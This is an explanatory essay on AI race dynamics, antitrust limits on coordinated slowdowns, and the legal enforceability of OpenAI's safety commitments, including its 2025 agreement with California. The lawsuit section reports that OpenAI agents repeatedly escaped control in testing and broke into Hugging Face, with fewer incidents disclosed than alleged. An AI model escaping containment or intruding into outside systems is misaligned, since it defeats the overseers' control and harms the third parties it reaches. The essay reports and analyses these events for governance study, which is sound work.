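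If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses its safety level s to maximize s times its chance of winning. When both choose the same level, each team's chance is one half, and it falls by 1/μ for each unit of safety that team adds. The best choice is where ½ − s/μ = 0, or s = μ/2. With μ = 1, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. With public capabilities, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of catastrophe is 67%. Knowing capabilities makes the race safer when one team is far ahead, but it adds enough danger to close races to make the average worse.

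Real companies know roughly how good their own systems are, though, so the useful comparison is between keeping that knowledge private and sharing it. With μ = 1, the model gives a 67% risk either way, so disclosure does no harm on average. With μ = 2, where skill matters more relative to cutting corners, disclosure raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

The grim result for close races assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies races in which a lead improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins, and finds that openness can then reduce the danger. One reason is that a team that can't see its rivals' progress may cut corners out of fear of a rival that is actually far behind.

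It is uncertain which assumption fits AI. A company is in a race like Armstrong's if it expects automated research to make a lead of weeks permanent, but not if leads come and go, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in November 2026. The two companies were level on public scores that month, and both announced more restraint. Armstrong's model would not predict this, although the companies may also have been responding to the summer's accidents and to pressure from their staff.

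Applying a shared line would reveal less about who is ahead than applying either company's promise. To apply Anthropic's trigger, somebody has to find out how large its lead is, and even learning only that the lead was too small would tell Anthropic that a rival was close behind. With a shared line, an evaluator only has to report whether each model is above or below it, so two companies that are both below would learn very little about which of them was ahead.

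### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

A joint slowdown is an agreement among rivals to compete less, which competition law exists to prevent. The Sherman Act in the United States prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar ban. Companies that break either can face very large fines.

Good intentions are a weak defense under American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition and a private group could not overrule it. An AI company that told a judge competition itself was unsafe would be making almost the same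 argument.

Competition law covers agreements about technology as well as agreements about price. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies would argue that a joint slowdown is different because it holds back a danger rather than a benefit to the public, but officials would first have to accept that description.

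*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) checks the kinds of cooperation that AI safety researchers had proposed against competition law, mainly European, and finds real but manageable tensions. European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. A short pause tied to a specific danger might meet these conditions. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it would be less likely to meet the last one, because the two companies would probably be the strongest in the market.

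The legal risk also depends on how companies coordinate. If the two companies shared the scores of their unreleased models, each would learn the other's commercial secrets, so it is safer to send the scores to an evaluator who reports only what the agreement needs. A company can announce its own pause without asking anyone. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government. This protection is one good reason for both companies to ask for legislation, although critics suspect they want rules that suit themselves.

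Uncertainty about antitrust law may be doing more harm than the law itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the companies that working with competitors could draw scrutiny from regulators, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what safety coordination is allowed. The Lawfare article argues that this uncertainty discourages cooperation, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. American antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. There appears to be no official guidance yet on a joint pause, and Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support".

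## Who can enforce a company's promise: OpenAI's agreement with California

US states, as well as rivals, could hold an AI company to its word. California and Delaware already have written commitments from OpenAI. In 2025 the company wanted to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation. Because a nonprofit controlled the business, the two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Both agreed not to object in return for the commitments.

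OpenAI and the state signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27. Delaware issued a parallel statement, summarized in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California agreement is probably the best example of an AI company's voluntary promises gaining legal backing. OpenAI can rewrite its Charter or its Preparedness Framework on its own, but it can't end the agreement without the state's written consent.

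### What OpenAI agreed to

The company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, requires directors to disregard stockholders' profits on safety and security issues and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

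California gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in the nonprofit's special voting rights. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. A San Francisco court settles disputes. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to ask the court for an order. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, so a rival could not easily sue under it.

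The agreement doesn't define "safety and security issues". It describes the committee's powers partly by referring to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The agreement explicitly lets the committee halt releases, but standing down would mostly mean halting development. The committee also has an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety, but it is unclear whether starting a training run is one of them.

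### Did the Charter become binding?

The two states described the Charter differently. OpenAI agreed with California that it "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use to execute the Mission". According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the commitments include *using* those principles. The commitment could be read as requiring OpenAI only to keep the Charter published, or also to follow it, which would include no longer competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI.

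Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer co-wrote for a coalition of critics, concludes that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally. As a guest on the podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), Whitmer said that he would have liked to see some of the Charter in the certificate, but that it was not there. The website 80,000 Hours nevertheless calls the promise "binding" in its summary of the episode.

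The narrow reading is probably right for California. OpenAI agreed to publish a document, and the rest of the sentence describes what is in it. A judge who reads contracts as strictly as the Delaware Supreme Court did in the Johnson & Johnson case would be unlikely to find a duty to help a competitor in that sentence. Delaware's wording is a better basis for a lawsuit, but the state would still have to prove that a rival was "close" and "value-aligned", terms OpenAI never defined. The California agreement doesn't specify whether OpenAI may edit the Charter, and changing the Charter is not among the events that require notice.

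The Charter may have had more legal force before the restructuring. In a 2025 letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's operating company had a contractual duty, enforceable by the states, to put the mission and the Charter first. The 2025 agreements seem to have weakened the Charter's legal position but kept it in place, which one of Delaware's lawyers called "one of the key concessions that we got".

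A stronger legal argument starts from the directors' duty to the mission. Whether to keep racing a rival that is close to AGI is plausibly a safety issue, and the Charter is good evidence of what the mission requires. The directors would be breaking the certificate if their reason for refusing to stand down was to protect investors, but probably not if they honestly thought OpenAI would build AGI more safely than the rival.

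The duty to publish probably kept the Charter online after OpenAI announced new principles without the promise in April 2026, since taking it down would have been an obvious breach. The notice rule could also slow OpenAI down if it tried to keep the promise by assisting a rival through a merger, because it would have to give California three weeks' notice before a merger that changed who controlled the company.

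### The first year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's record on 20 terms of the agreements, using public information.

| Finding | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

Even determined critics could confirm compliance with only five of the terms, a quarter of the total. Two of those five required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California and to publish the Charter. The critics mostly used "presumed" to mean that they saw no sign of a breach.

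The best evidence that the agreement works comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He testified in May that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. OpenAI has not explained the delays.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the agents' earlier escapes before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the company's board and the nonprofit's, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the agreement gives the nonprofit a much larger role.

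The two boards also have nearly the same members. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and in September it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, by another group of critics, that makes two such directors out of 11. The other nine also direct the company they are supposed to oversee. Directors who serve on both boards know the company well, but they are less likely to overrule a decision they helped to make.

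OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress toward its mission, and the first was due in late October. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in this report whether it still stands by its promise to assist a rival, and to explain how it would keep that promise. OpenAI has defended its conduct more generally. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with California's attorney general, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

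*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately favor money when it conflicts with their mission. Kolter's two delays are slight evidence against this, although a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than standing down.

### Other ways to enforce a promise

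Several other laws might apply to a company that broke its promise to stand down.

| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 agreement | California's attorney general | OpenAI broke a term | Court order |
| Charity law | Attorneys general, and sometimes donors | Misuse of charitable assets or a breach of duty to the mission | Return of assets, removal of directors |
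| Delaware company law | Large shareholders | Directors ignored the public benefit | Court order |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | The developer broke its own published safety framework, or misled the public about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's unfair competition law | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court order, restitution; for prosecutors, also up to $2,500 per violation |
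| Public nuisance | Mainly public prosecutors | Interference with rights shared by the public | Order to end the nuisance |

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued under charity law, arguing that it had broken a charitable trust by turning into a business. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. In May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

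The time limit for suing was three years. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019, while Musk argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's investment in 2023. Anyone trying to enforce the Charter could face the same dispute over timing. OpenAI might argue that the breach began in 2019, when Microsoft gained a veto over mergers, or in April 2026, when the promise disappeared from OpenAI's principles. If a company abandons a promise gradually, its opponents may never have an obvious moment to sue.

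Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit, but in Delaware they normally need to own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. Once a company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough, so many more investors could sue OpenAI after it went public. They would probably still lose an ordinary case, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. OpenAI's rule about safety decisions is stricter, and Whitmer thinks it improves shareholders' chances.

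California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine for one violation equals about 20 minutes of revenue at OpenAI's rate in the second quarter of 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI disputed an earlier claim that it had broken the law.

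Laws against deception apply to companies' statements to the public. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Private groups can also sue. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits, asks a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Since 2023, California's highest court has allowed advocacy groups to count their own spending on fighting a harmful practice as lost money.

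But deception law works much better for statements of fact than for promises. If OpenAI meant its promise when it made it in 2018 and changed its mind later, the promise was not a lie at the time. The company could still be misleading people today if it publishes a Charter it has privately decided to ignore.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs of escapes and breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had disclosed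 only 27 of these incidents. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions the state had secured ensured "safety will be prioritized". A year later he sued under the unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than for breach of the 2025 agreement. Those laws allowed him to seek penalties, which the agreement does not provide, and he did not have to show what OpenAI's directors had been thinking.

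The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents for each of the two defendants, at $2,500 each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading communication, the total could be very large. In an earlier California case about pelvic implants, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million for about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

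The court orders could matter more than the money. A judge who found that OpenAI's tests were a public nuisance could forbid some of them until the company had adequate safeguards. The court would then, in effect, have set a danger threshold for the company. The state also sued fairly quickly by legal standards, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

Getting evidence was harder. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded mostly with public information and redacted messages. If a state has this much trouble learning about past incidents, it would probably have even more trouble learning what OpenAI privately thinks of a rival's progress.

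### Proving what a company believed

Anthropic's duty to delay can end when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The company can be badly wrong about its lead and still keep its promise, so a plaintiff would have to prove that its executives did not believe what they said. Test scores seldom prove that, because the margin of error in a measured lead is wide enough for honest people to disagree.

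Internal records are the best evidence of insincerity, as they were in the Johnson & Johnson case. But a company that knows its messages may end up in court can be more careful about what it writes down.

American securities law deals with a similar problem when companies give investors their opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it reached the opinion. If Anthropic had barely looked into whether it had a significant lead but told investors it had none, they might have a case.

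A promise to stand down could therefore include duties that are easier to check, such as assessing the company's lead every month, recording the evidence and having named directors vote on the result. It is much easier to prove that a company skipped an assessment than that it lied about what it believed. The directors could still reach the wrong answer, but they would have to give reasons that a court could later examine.

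### Do enforceable promises shrink?

Companies have a mixed record of keeping promises that nobody can enforce. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Jennifer Wang and colleagues in 2025, scored 16 companies' public conduct against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so some may have had good security that they didn't make public.

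METR's review of safety policies is a simpler test of whether companies keep their promises. Twenty companies eventually signed commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which included publishing a policy for severe risks. By late 2025, METR had found twelve published policies. Publishing a document is far easier than stopping work, so these figures probably overstate how likely companies are to stand down.

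Legal enforcement might improve that record, but it may also lead companies to promise less. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the duty to halt development at the Critical level and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. OpenAI had committed to working with outside testers, but in the new framework it wrote that it "may" seek their input. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

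This is fairly good evidence that companies keep their most demanding promises out of documents that a state can enforce, but it doesn't show that enforcement makes the public worse off. OpenAI kept the stronger framework as a voluntary policy and suspended some work on Astra while that framework was in force. Companies also scale back voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

A weaker promise can also do more good if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a promise to halt development would prevent ten serious accidents if kept, but has only a 20% chance of being kept. On average, it would prevent two. An enforceable promise that would prevent only three, but has a 90% chance of being kept, would prevent 2.7 on average. A weaker promise to stand down could still do less good than a stronger one, because it might not stop the race at all.

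SB 53 encourages weak promises because it lets each developer write most of the rules that the state will enforce. In the 2025 agreement, by contrast, the attorneys general could insist on terms that OpenAI might not have offered, because OpenAI needed them not to object. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If that requires changing the nonprofit's rights, California will get 21 days' notice and another chance to bargain.
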